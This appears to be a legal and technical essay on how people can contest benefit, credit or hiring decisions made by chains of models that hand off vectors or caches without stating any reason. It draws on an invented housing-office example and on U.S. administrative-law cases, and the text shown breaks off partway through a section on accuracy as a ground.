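# Contesting automated decisions when no step in the pipeline stated a reason

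## How a chain of models can decide without stating a reason

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely settles, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant a loan, or invite an applicant to an interview. Early systems applied written rules, so an official could usually find the rule behind a refusal. Many current systems are pipelines, chains of models and rules in which each stage works on the output of the one before. The output passed from one stage to the next, called a handoff, can be text, a single score, or a long list of numbers that only another model can use. If every handoff is numerical, the pipeline can refuse someone without any stage producing a written explanation of what counted against them.

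A refusal without a stated reason is hard to deal with in law. A court reviewing a public agency's decision ordinarily examines its ground, meaning the fact and the rule on which the agency officially based it. Due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, includes notice of what a person has to answer. Various statutes require lenders and employers to explain an adverse decision, and discrimination law often begins with the criterion that excluded someone. All of these depend on somebody being able to name a reason. A person who wants to contest a decision, that is, to argue that it was wrong and should change, normally starts from that reason.

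### An invented example

In this invented case, a public housing office runs a pipeline that it bought from a vendor. Model A, a language model, reads a claimant's application form, payslips, tenancy agreement and correspondence. It outputs a vector, an ordered list of 4,096 numbers, with no written summary. Model B turns the vector into a risk score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stage C is a plain rule that refuses any claim scoring above 0.65, so it refuses this one and sends a letter whose only explanation is "criteria not met". The vendor has sold the same pipeline to an employer, who uses it to screen job applicants.

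The record of this claim contains, at most, the file, the 4,096 numbers, the score, the threshold and the letter. From it, a caseworker can truthfully report that the score exceeded the threshold, but that explanation contains nothing about the claimant. Suppose that the claimant moved house four times in two years, and that the moves pushed the score up. Frequent moving would be an unverbalized feature, meaning something about the person that affected the outcome but that no stage put into words. The claimant may have a good explanation, such as a landlord who sold the building, but has no way of knowing that it is relevant. The office can't discover the feature by reading its own records either.

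### What one model can pass to another

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a language model replaces each token with a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates every token's vector using the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks one token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the output is complete.

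In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of methods for passing internal numbers between language models, Liu (2026) distinguishes the main kinds of numbers a builder can pass. An embedding, in Liu's strict sense, is the vector that represents a token before the first layer. It holds the least information because it includes no context. A hidden state is the vector that a complete layer outputs for a token. It reflects both the token and the text before it, so the last token's hidden state can represent a whole document.

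The key-value cache, or KV cache, is much larger. In each layer, the model computes three vectors for every token, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values and d is the length of the vectors. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in the cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. A latent handoff consists of any of these internal numbers, whether an embedding, a hidden state or a cache.

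*Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent can pass another its cache instead of a written message. Agent A processes its input and generates its output, which leaves it with a cache covering both. Agent B has a smaller cache, which covers only its own standing instructions. The system appends A's keys and values to B's at every layer and shifts the position markers in A's keys so that they continue where B's instructions end. B then generates its answer as if it had read A's text, although it has received none. The method assumes that both agents run the same model, the only case Jin and colleagues covered. Different models arrange the numbers in their caches differently, so connecting them requires training a translator, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues did in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026).

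Outside this research literature, "embedding" has a looser meaning. Banks and recruiters use it for one vector that summarizes a whole customer or résumé, often taken from the last token's hidden state. The 4,096 numbers in the housing example are an embedding in this looser sense, but strictly they are a hidden state. Model B never receives the file, so the vector is its only information about the claimant. Chen and colleagues call a model in this position "context-unaware".

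### Why builders leave the words out

When one model sends another a text message, the sender has to generate it one token at a time, and the receiver has to process those tokens before it can begin its own work. Sending numbers instead avoids much of this delay, though moving them also takes time. According to Liu, sending numbers is faster only if the time saved exceeds the sum of the setup time, the payload's size divided by the bandwidth, and the time to align the numbers and insert them into the receiver.

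Transfer time depends heavily on the size of the payload. *Cartridges* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, gives 84 gigabytes as the size of the cache that Llama 70B, an openly available model, needs for a text of 128,000 tokens. At that rate, the cache for a benefit file of 3,000 tokens would be about 2 gigabytes and take about 1.6 seconds to send over a ten-gigabit network link. A single vector of 4,096 numbers takes up at most 16 kilobytes and would take almost no time to send.

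The other motive is to avoid losing information. When a model picks one token, its message leaves out the probabilities of all the others, so a reader can't tell how close the choice was. Liu measures the loss in bits. A token chosen from a vocabulary of V tokens conveys at most log₂V bits, or about 15 to 17 for typical vocabularies. The hidden state behind that choice, with 4,096 numbers, has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits, which is a conservative figure.

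| Handoff | Raw size |
|---|---|
| A score with two decimals, such as 0.71 | under 7 bits |
| One token of text | 15 to 17 bits |
| A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each | 65,536 bits |
| The same vector at 32 bits each | 131,072 bits |
| Llama 70B's cache, for each token of input | about 5 million bits |

As Liu acknowledges, comparing one vector with one token favors the vector, since a message can have many tokens. At 16 bits per token, matching the vector's 40,000 bits takes 2,500 tokens, or perhaps four pages of prose. A builder could ask model A for four pages, but they would take longer to produce and would not necessarily contain the same information as the vector.

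A model does not necessarily use all of a vector's capacity. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text one vector can hold. They froze a language model and then, for each text separately, adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, reproduced texts of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of the tokens correct. But ordinary prose is predictable, so the model could have guessed many of those tokens without the vector. The researchers therefore measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector itself removed. It removed roughly 4,900 bits for published books and 4,500 for random words, about 7% of the 65,536 raw bits available at 16-bit precision.

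How much one vector can store depends partly on the model that reads it. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that the amount rises with that model's depth and width. Both experiments also searched for the best possible vector. Model A did not, so an investigator would probably recover less from its 4,096 numbers than these results suggest. Even 4,500 bits would be more than enough to record that a claimant had moved four times.

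How much of a handed-off cache the receiver needs also depends on whether it has the source text. Chen and colleagues blanked out parts of a cache divided into 288 groups and measured the receiver's accuracy. With the source text and only 10 groups, the receiver solved 88.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 91.7% with all 288. Without the source text, accuracy stayed low up to 150 groups and recovered only beyond that. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026), an audit of relayed caches, separates what a cache contributes in general from what it contributes about the particular example. Liu warns that "representation richness is not the same as useful information".

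In the housing example, the later stages then discard nearly all the information. A two-decimal score between 0 and 1 has 101 possible values, and stage C reduces those to a yes or a no. An official can read the score, but it contains too little to identify any fact in the file. The vector may well contain the fact, but in a form that no official can read.

### Lost, unfaithful and absent reasons

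People can find themselves without a usable reason for quite different causes, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Sometimes a model stated a reason, but nobody kept it. In a variant of the example, model A sends model B the sentence "two of the six payslips are missing", and the software deletes it once B has answered. A log would have preserved it. Multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide up a task, are prone to this. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) covers the case where an auditor has one continuous output text and no record of which agent wrote which part. Its method puts a keyed statistical mark in each agent's choice of tokens, which the auditor can use to identify who wrote each part. The mark cannot recover a message that never entered the final text.

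Some latent handoffs belong in this group. In the scheme of Jin and colleagues, the cache that reaches agent B covers text that agent A has generated, so the operator could have saved that text. If the builder instead takes the cache as soon as A has processed its input, A generates no text and there is nothing to save. Liu identifies skipping this generation step as the main source of the speed-up in cache methods.

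A pipeline can also record a reason that is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what produced the outcome. In another version of the example, model A emits the vector and adds a sentence for the file, "income evidence incomplete", but model B works from the vector alone. The record would look the same whether the missing evidence or the house moves raised the score. Liu recommends this type of hybrid channel, with a short visible text beside the latent payload, where auditors need access, provided that the builder binds the text and payload to each other cryptographically and semantically. The semantic binding is harder, because a digital seal can prove that the sentence traveled with the vector but not that it describes the vector.

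In the housing case as first set out, no stage wrote a reason, so there was none to delete and there is none to test for faithfulness. Model A turned a file into numbers, model B turned those numbers into one number, and stage C turned that number into a refusal. If the office asks another model tomorrow why the claim failed, it will get a generated reason, meaning one that a tool produces after the decision and did not write down at the time. Better archiving would not help, because an archive can only hold what some stage produced. The hardest legal questions about pipelines arise from decisions like this one, where no reason was ever put into words.

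Agents that exchange text may still exchange messages that no official can follow, a borderline case between a lost reason and an absent one. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) reports early experiments in which groups of agents developed their own languages. A log in such a language is not much more useful to a claimant than a vector.

### How common each kind of handoff is

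Pipelines that turn vectors into scores are in ordinary commercial use. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest real match to the housing example, a model at the digital bank Nubank that predicts whether a borrower will default. The model converts each transaction into tokens for the amount, date and description, then runs the customer's history through a transformer, the layered design that language models use. The last token's vector represents the customer, and another network turns that vector into a score. Nubank deployed the system to all its customers in one market, over 100 million people.

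Credit models commonly use features that analysts build by hand from the transaction record, an older method that Braithwaite and colleagues grant is "relatively interpretable". A hand-built feature has a name that a lender can put in a letter, such as the number of late payments in six months, but the numbers in a learned vector have no names. Nubank's model keeps some named features, which a second network processes alongside the transaction history. Part of its input therefore remains easy to describe, though the vector's share of the outcome does not.

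Other financial firms are moving in the same direction, at different speeds. *TREASURE* (2025) describes a Visa model that supplies embeddings to specialized applications, although in November 2025 its developers were still working toward full deployment. *EventGPT* (2026) describes another banking model, PRAGMA, as serving credit scoring, fraud detection and customer lifetime value from a single backbone. Braithwaite and colleagues note that PRAGMA's published results are offline, so it is better evidence of how such models are designed than of how they are used. The design still makes the vendor in the housing example plausible, because once a model turns a person's history into a vector, a seller can attach a new scorer for each new customer.

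According to *Synapse* (2026), large-scale retrieval in recruitment relies mainly on embeddings, and production systems typically run as cascades of several stages. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (Yashwant, Dubey et al., 2026) describes a system from the staffing company ManpowerGroup. A language model first parses job descriptions and résumés into structured text. An embedding model converts the text into vectors, and a search ranks candidates by how close their vectors are to the job's. A second search ranks them by matching keywords. The system then merges the two rankings by giving each candidate 1/(k + rank) from each list and adding the two fractions, with k commonly set at 60. At that setting, a candidate who comes tenth on both lists gets 1/70 + 1/70, or about 0.029. One who comes third by vector and fortieth by keyword gets 1/63 + 1/100, or about 0.026, and so ranks lower.

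Some steps in this pipeline produce reasons. Yashwant and colleagues also apply business rules on distance, availability and clients' exclusion lists, and a recruiter can tell a rejected candidate which rule applied. The parsed text is readable, so someone could find an error in it, such as a missed driving licence, and show it to the candidate. But when a candidate passes every rule and ranks low because of vector distance, the system holds only a position in a list. *Mira-Embeddings-V1* (2026) adds a small second model that scores how far a candidate falls outside the boundaries of the role, then subtracts a small multiple of that score from the vector similarity. This score is labelled "role mismatch", but it does not identify what failed to match.

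Latent handoffs between language models differ from the cache transfers that happen between machines every day. In *Prefill-as-a-Service*, Qin, He and colleagues (2026) describe it as standard in large-scale services for one group of machines to process the prompt and pass the cache to another group, which generates the answer. That transfer normally stays within a single model and continues one computation, so it puts no unreadable message between two decision-makers. In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) report that when a service switches models partway through, the new model has to process the whole prompt again, and they propose a way to avoid this.

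Research on latent communication between models has grown quickly. Liu's survey, which covers work up to 15 July 2026, compares eighteen methods, and more have followed. Papers on these methods report gains in speed, and sometimes in accuracy, on benchmarks of mathematics, coding and question answering. The methods are not yet common in practice. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) still describes most systems as communicating in natural language. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* that deployed multi-agent systems coordinate "exclusively through natural language".

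A search found no documented latent handoff between language models in a decision about someone's benefits, credit or job, but a company could run such a system without publishing anything about it. Liu lists four conditions that favor latent handoffs: closely coupled models, an intermediate message that the user does not need to see, a shared or alignable internal format, and pressure to answer fast. These give some idea of where one might appear first. A lender that approves purchases at the checkout is under pressure to answer fast, whereas a housing office that takes three weeks over a claim is not. The housing example does not depend on this research, because it needs only a language model that emits one vector and a second model that scores it. Nubank already runs something close to that.

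## What a reason is, and how it differs from a cause or an explanation

Someone who asks why the housing office refused the claim may be asking what entitled the office to refuse, what led the pipeline to produce a refusal, or what the office is prepared to tell the claimant. Philosophers of action make similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favor of an action, from motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to count in its favor, and explanatory reasons, which account for an action without necessarily justifying it. In one of its examples, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which counts in its favor, but some members of the government support it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

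A motivating reason exists only if somebody thought about what to do. Nobody in the housing office considered the claim, so there may be no such reason. The concepts of ground, cause and explanation fit the case better.

A ground is the official basis of a decision, and it consists of a fact and a rule. Suppose a benefit scheme excludes anyone with more than $10,000 in savings, and the office refuses a claimant on the basis that they have $12,000. The claimant can dispute the fact if the account belongs to a sister, or the rule if the limit went up in April. A ground is official in that an office adopts it and then has to defend it.

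A cause is anything in the inputs or the system that helped produce the outcome. The usual test is to change one thing, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the outcome changes. If the score would have been 0.58 with one house move instead of four, the moves were a cause. The threshold was also a cause, because a score of 0.71 would have passed if the threshold had been 0.75. The vendor's choice of training data was another. Every decision has many causes, and someone has to choose which ones are worth mentioning.

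An explanation is an account, given to someone, of how or why an outcome came about. Its usefulness depends on who receives it and what they want to know, so even a true explanation can be useless to a particular person.

In the housing case, the cause is a pattern in the 4,096 numbers, which model A derived partly from the changes of address. The ground would be a rule of the benefit scheme applied to a fact about the claimant, and the office has given none. The explanation might be "your score was 0.71", which is true but includes no rule of the scheme. The same differences can arise when people decide. An official who dislikes a claimant may search the file for a fault, find a late form, and refuse the claim for lateness. The late form is the ground, and possibly a sound one, but the cause is the official's dislike.

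The office could argue that it has a ground because stage C applied a rule, the threshold, to a fact, the score. Whether this is right depends on the scheme. If the legislation let the office refuse anyone whose assessed risk exceeds a published level, a score of 0.71 against a threshold of 0.65 would be a ground, though a thin one, since the claimant could dispute little except whether the scoring was sound. If the scheme lists conditions of entitlement and none of them is a score, the threshold is only a setting in the vendor's software, and exceeding it is not a ground for refusal.

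### A lottery, a hunch and a strange score

Suppose that 900 people qualify for 100 apartments and the office draws lots. The complete ground for turning someone away is that a rule allocates the apartments by draw and this person's number did not come up. So a ground need not concern a person's merits, and a loser can still contest the result, for instance by showing that the office left a name out of the draw. Unlike a lottery, a score of 0.71 classes the claimant as a bad risk, and that classification may be wrong.

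A doctor's hunch is a harder case. The doctor orders a scan because a patient looks wrong, but can't say how. If the hospital's rules make clinical judgment sufficient, that judgment is the ground, while the cause is presumably something the doctor saw, such as the patient's color or breathing. This is the closest human counterpart to a latent handoff, because information affects the outcome without being put into words. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that much official decision-making relies on this kind of intuition. Still, the doctor can look again and perhaps put part of the hunch into words, and a colleague can examine the same patient. The housing office could also have a caseworker read the file for a second opinion, but that would be a new decision and would not reveal what raised the score.

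Some scores use factors that people can read but can't make sense of. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, discuss a finding that employees who installed a web browser that had not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could state that criterion in one line and still be unable to say why it works. Selbst and Barocas call such a model nonintuitive, meaning that people can identify the statistical relationship but can't tell a sensible story about it. They distinguish this from inscrutability, where the rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that they "defy practical inspection and resist comprehension".

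They call a model inscrutable if a person cannot work out in their head what it would do with a different input. Working this out is easiest when the model has few inputs and its output changes steadily with each one, always in the same direction and without sudden jumps. A caseworker can do it for stage C of the housing pipeline, but not for model A or model B.

A model may also be hard to understand because its features, like the numbers in the vector, have no ready meaning. Selbst and Barocas noticed this problem in 2018 but thought it a lesser concern, because the models that allocated credit and similar opportunities mostly used features that experts had built by hand. That description does not fit Nubank's learned vectors or the housing pipeline. Even a perfect list of what influenced model B's output would consist of entries like "the 2,217th number was high".

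Selbst and Barocas want a sensible description of a model's rules when the model is inscrutable, and an explanation of why the rules are what they are when it is nonintuitive. They look for that explanation in records of how the builders developed the model, including the options they rejected. An office could easily solve the first problem and still face the second, because it might learn exactly how the score depended on the file without understanding why.

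People tend to fill that gap with intuition, which is unreliable. One model that predicted deaths from pneumonia, for example, associated asthma with a lower risk. Doctors could see that this was misleading, because patients with asthma had come to hospital sooner and received faster care. Selbst and Barocas ask what anyone would have made of the association if the factor had been skin cancer, which is neither plainly relevant nor plainly absurd. In another case, researchers found that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. When Selbst and Barocas wrote about it, they disagreed over which animal had been standing in the snow, and either version would have sounded convincing. Intuition is similarly unreliable when the factor is frequent moving. Almost anyone can explain why it might signal an unreliable tenant, but that explanation leaves out tenants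 who moved because their landlord sold the building.

### What stated reasons do

A stated reason lets a person correct mistakes. Arvind Salem (2026) reports in *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, that an algorithm in Arkansas cut an amputee's hours of home care because the patient had no "foot problems". Anyone who hears that reason can see the error. A score alone gives the claimant nothing comparable. Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that a person who learns that their risk score was 0.73 can't verify it, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. Stewart separates explanation, which answers "why this decision?", from contestation, which answers "was it correct?"

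Stewart also collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. People who obtained at least some of the evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those who obtained none won 1 of 11. This is weak support for the claim that obtaining evidence helps people win. The second group has only 11 cases, one researcher coded all the cases, and Stewart expects that selection explains much of the gap, since stronger cases may be more likely to yield evidence.

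Reasons also let a reviewer check legality. When the office gives a ground, a judge can compare the rule with the scheme and the fact with the file. The vector alone does not help with either check, and a judge who has only a score can ask little more than whether the office had the power to use scores at all. Judges also need reasons for their own work. Deeks (2019), writing about algorithms that predict reoffending, expects judges to demand explanations because they must give reasons for a sentence and may be reversed on appeal.

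Having to write a reason disciplines the writer. A caseworker who begins "you have moved four times, and therefore" has to finish the sentence with a rule of the scheme, and may discover that there isn't one. Nobody writes that sentence when a pipeline refuses a claim. The pipeline's builders do face some discipline earlier, when they choose what to predict and from which data. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms force this "new level of specificity" on people. But those choices concern the system as a whole, not the individual claimant's case.

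Numbers are most useful for comparing like cases. The office can sort claimants by score and check that it treated everyone with a score of 0.71 the same way, a check most offices can't make on their caseworkers' judgments. But two people with that score may have nothing else in common. Software can make a finer comparison by using the vectors to find the successful claimant whose 4,096 numbers are closest to this claimant's. That closeness reflects what model A learned during training, and the similarities that matter under the scheme may be quite different.

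Selbst and Barocas mention further purposes. One is respect for a person's dignity, which they think is important but hard to weigh against accuracy or fairness. Another is recourse, meaning what people can change about themselves to get a different decision next time. They are wary of making recourse the main goal, because advice on how to pass takes the rule as given and shifts responsibility for a bad outcome onto the person it hurt. For example, moving less often would be poor advice for someone whose landlord had sold the building, and it would not reverse the refusal they had already received.

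### Whether machines should have to do better than people

If stated reasons are so useful, the obvious reply is that human officials often give poor ones. Zerilli and colleagues suspect that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Applied to legal review, the argument runs as follows:

1. Officials cannot report the true causes of their own decisions.
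2. Courts do not probe officials' minds to find those causes.
3. A machine's decisions should meet no higher standard than an official's.
4. So a plausible ground is enough for a machine's decision too.

The claim that officials cannot report the true causes of their decisions has some merit. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of hiring committees, which report that a candidate's references are unconvincing but never describe what happened in the members' brains. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who attribute the special unease about algorithms to a mistaken belief that we understand how people decide.

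The objection is that people who ask for a reason want to know which facts settled the decision, not what the official's neurons did. An official who read a bank statement, noted the balance and refused the claim can usually report correctly that the balance settled it. A lawyer can test that report by cross-examination, and the official's notes and treatment of other claimants may contradict it. Oaths help less than they appear to, because the fear of perjury deters lying but doesn't correct an official who is sincerely mistaken about what drove the decision.

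Comparison with other cases can catch both, and a machine is easier to examine this way. An investigator can't ask an official to decide the same claim afresh with one fact changed, but can rerun the pipeline with one house move instead of four. Kleinberg and colleagues make this point about discrimination, which is hard to prove against people because their motives are ambiguous. They add that the benefit depends on legal requirements that make the examination possible. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) likewise argues that people often overstate technical opacity, since a company can disclose a lot about even the most opaque model. So the premise is weaker for machines than for people, because an operator with the right records can find out far more about the causes of a pipeline's decision than an official could report about their own.

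**Courts do not probe officials' minds.** The authority for this is *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a U.S. Supreme Court case about what market agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies had deposed the Secretary of Agriculture, who had set their rates, and questioned him at trial about how he studied the record, whom he consulted and why he disregarded a subordinate's memorandum. The Court held that he "should never have been subjected to this examination". It reasoned that questioning a judge in that way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that administrators deserved the same respect.

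The Secretary, however, had issued elaborate findings. The Court upheld his order based on those findings and a record of 1,340 printed pages, plus exhibits, before it turned to the deposition. *Morgan* therefore protects the thinking behind a decision that already has a stated basis, and the housing office has stated none. Its rationale also does not apply easily to a pipeline, because rerunning one does not intrude on anyone's independence.

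The deference also has a limit. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court found this reason contrived and sent the matter back. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, as Courthouse News reported, that administrative law exists so that agencies "offer genuine justifications for important decisions". A defender of the argument can fairly answer that Roberts called the circumstances unusual, and that courts ordinarily take a stated ground at face value.

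**Machines should meet no higher standard.** Salem accepts that courts check an agency's procedures as a substitute for knowing its real reasons, but argues that they do so from necessity. Government can't avoid human imperfection, but it can avoid using AI. He adds that officials swear oaths, work under freedom of information laws, and have civil service and whistleblower protection that lets them speak candidly. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, similarly argues that societies tolerate fallible officials partly because standards and appeals limit the damage. These safeguards still bind the people who buy and run a pipeline, but in the housing case none of those people looked at the claim.

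Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but denies that this settles anything. People are opaque in fairly uniform and familiar ways, so we know roughly how they go wrong. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly, and may go wrong in ways that nobody has learned to expect, including new and better hidden forms of racism. A single frozen version of a pipeline is steadier than any caseworker, which is a reason to test each version thoroughly, but the vendor can replace it next month. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, would instead ask whether human or digital procedures work better. That seems the right question for a government choosing a system, but it doesn't help a claimant whom the better system has wrongly refused.

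Even if the argument succeeds, it helps the housing office less than it seems to. An official who refused a claim and wrote only "criteria not met" would have given no ground, plausible or otherwise, so equal treatment would require the office to produce one. The office could then be tempted to have another model write a suitable ground. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call this kind of after-the-fact explainable AI "fool's gold" and prefer models that people can interpret from the start, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

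The value of a merely plausible ground depends on how much choice the scheme leaves the office. If the claimant has $12,000 and the scheme bars anyone over $10,000, the refusal is correct whatever moved the score, and learning about the house moves would not change the outcome. If the scheme lets the office weigh the circumstances, the office could have decided either way. The factor that decided the case then matters, and a ground found afterwards leaves the claimant arguing against a consideration that played no part.

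## Judicial review when the agency has recorded no ground

American federal courts have a rule against upholding an agency's decision on a ground supplied afterwards. It comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, a dispute that reached the Supreme Court twice. Managers of a utility company had bought its preferred stock while it was reorganizing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange that stock for shares in the new company on the same terms as other holders. The Commission relied on what it took to be settled judge-made law about fiduciaries, people who must put others' interests before their own. In 1943 the Court found that the precedents did not support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers argued that its experience of reorganizations justified it, but the order had not relied on that experience, so the Court sent the case back. The Commission refused again,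 this time citing its experience and the purposes of the statute, and in 1947 the Court upheld the refusal.

*SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) contains the usual statement of the rule. When only an agency may make a decision, a court judges it "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency", and the agency must state those grounds clearly enough that judges need not guess at them. In *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), the Interstate Commerce Commission had licensed a new trucking company because existing carriers were refusing some freight, but it had not explained why it did not order them to carry it instead. The Court applied the rule and would not accept an explanation from the Commission's lawyers.

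Courts still apply the rule strictly. In *Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, a doctor asked the department to reconsider its refusal to remove an adverse report from a national database, and sent new evidence. The department replied that he was not eligible for further review, but argued in court that it had examined the evidence and rejected it on the merits. Oldham (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the department to its answer about eligibility, which its own guidebook contradicted, and reversed the dismissal of the doctor's claim.

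The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading interpretation is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court rejected a decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to its choice. Its decision is normally arbitrary if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that conflicts with the evidence or is too implausible to count as a difference of expert opinion.

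A separate provision, 5 U.S.C. 555(e), requires an agency to notify applicants promptly when it denies their requests. The notice must include a brief statement of the grounds, unless the agency is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory.

### The refusal in the housing case

These provisions bind federal agencies. A city housing office would be subject to state law, which often contains similar rules. For simplicity, we assume that a federal agency runs the office.

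The office gave no ground for the refusal, because "criteria not met" does not identify a criterion. Since a court may not supply a ground itself, it has no basis for upholding the refusal and must set it aside or send it back to the office.

A brief denial letter can be sufficient if it identifies the reason for the decision. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the official who charters national banks had rejected an application in a letter of a few lines, saying that he could not reach a favorable conclusion on "the need factor". The Supreme Court found the letter curt but sufficient because it identified the deciding finding, that the town did not need another bank, so the applicants knew what to dispute. The housing claimant does not know whether the problem is income, residence, family size or something else. The denial is also not self-explanatory, as it might be if the claimant had left the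 form blank.

A claimant can make this argument without discovering what raised the score. A claimant alleging that an agency relied on an improper factor ordinarily has to identify the factor and point to evidence, and the office's records don't mention the house moves. Objecting that the agency gave no ground only requires producing the letter. *Chenery* is therefore more useful against a latent handoff than *State Farm*'s bar on improper factors, even though that bar seems better suited to an unverbalized feature.

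The rule has an exception for decisions that the law requires. If the claimant's savings are undisputedly over the scheme's limit, a court may uphold the refusal despite the missing explanation, because sending the case back would be pointless. *Chenery* protects choices that Congress left to the agency, and the agency has no choice in this case.

### Adopting a stock reason at the end

The office could add a reason to the letter before sending it. For example, a clerk might see the refusal from stage C, open a menu and select "insufficient evidence of residence". The letter would then contain a ground that a court can review.

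If the clerk reads the file before choosing a menu entry, finds that a residence document is missing and concludes that the scheme requires refusal, a person has decided the claim on a ground. The score only caused the clerk to look, much as dislike caused the official in the earlier example to search for a late form, and the ground may still be sound. If the clerk picks whichever entry seems to fit, nobody has considered whether that entry justifies refusal. Time pressure pushes offices toward picking an entry this way. According to a post on government contracting at Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, decision support can turn into "decision replacement", leaving conclusions in the record with no documented weighing of alternatives.

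A claimant can attack a stock reason as a pretext, meaning that it is not the real reason. The main authority is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the census case described earlier. The evidence showed that the Commerce Secretary decided soon after taking office to add the citizenship question, and that his staff then looked for a department willing to request it. The Supreme Court rejected his explanation even though it accepted that the evidence before him could reasonably have supported the question. The Court also said that an agency may have other, unstated motives, so a claimant cannot win merely by showing that the score influenced the decision too.

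Salem, in The Regulatory Review, compares unexplained AI decisions to pretext, since both involve a gap between the stated and the actual reason. The comparison is imperfect because the housing office doesn't know the actual reason, so it isn't hiding it. But a record showing that stage C issued the refusal at 9:02 and the clerk selected a reason at 9:04 would be good evidence that the selected reason played no part in the refusal.

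The claimant first has to obtain those times, and judges normally consider only the record the agency produces. They allow questions beyond it only if there is a strong showing of bad faith or the record is plainly incomplete. The record was incomplete in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026). In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting body, cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants. The form letters cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed who had selected the grants or how. McMahon, the trial judge, ruled in December 2025 that she could not review the terminations on that record. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents.

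They showed that a DOGE employee had pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The employee requested a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. The endowment's acting chairman, whose name was on the letters, had not typed the signature and did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT.

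In May 2026 McMahon held the terminations unlawful because they violated the First Amendment and equal protection and because DOGE had no authority over the grants. She declined to exercise jurisdiction over the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the judgment does not decide what *State Farm* requires of an agency that uses AI. Her account of the earlier ruling is still relevant because it treats the selection criteria, and the use of keyword searches and AI, as part of what a court needs to tell whether stated justifications reflect the actual decision.

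The government also argued that any discriminatory classification was ChatGPT's, not its own. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", as PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports. By the same reasoning, the housing office could not disclaim responsibility for what its vendor's pipeline did.

However, ChatGPT had written its answers in words, which gave the plaintiffs much of their case. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) notes how rarely constitutional litigation produces such direct evidence. If the employee had compared vectors instead, the documents might have contained the search term and a column of similarity scores, but no absurd explanation to show the judge. A stock reason is therefore probably the office's most effective defense in practice, even when it is no better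 supported than the empty letter.

### Offering accuracy as the ground

The office could also say that it follows the pipeline because the pipeline is reliable. Suppose the vendor tested the pipeline on 10,000 past claims and it agreed with experienced caseworkers on 95% of them. The ground for refusal would then be that a well-tested system classed the claim as a bad risk.

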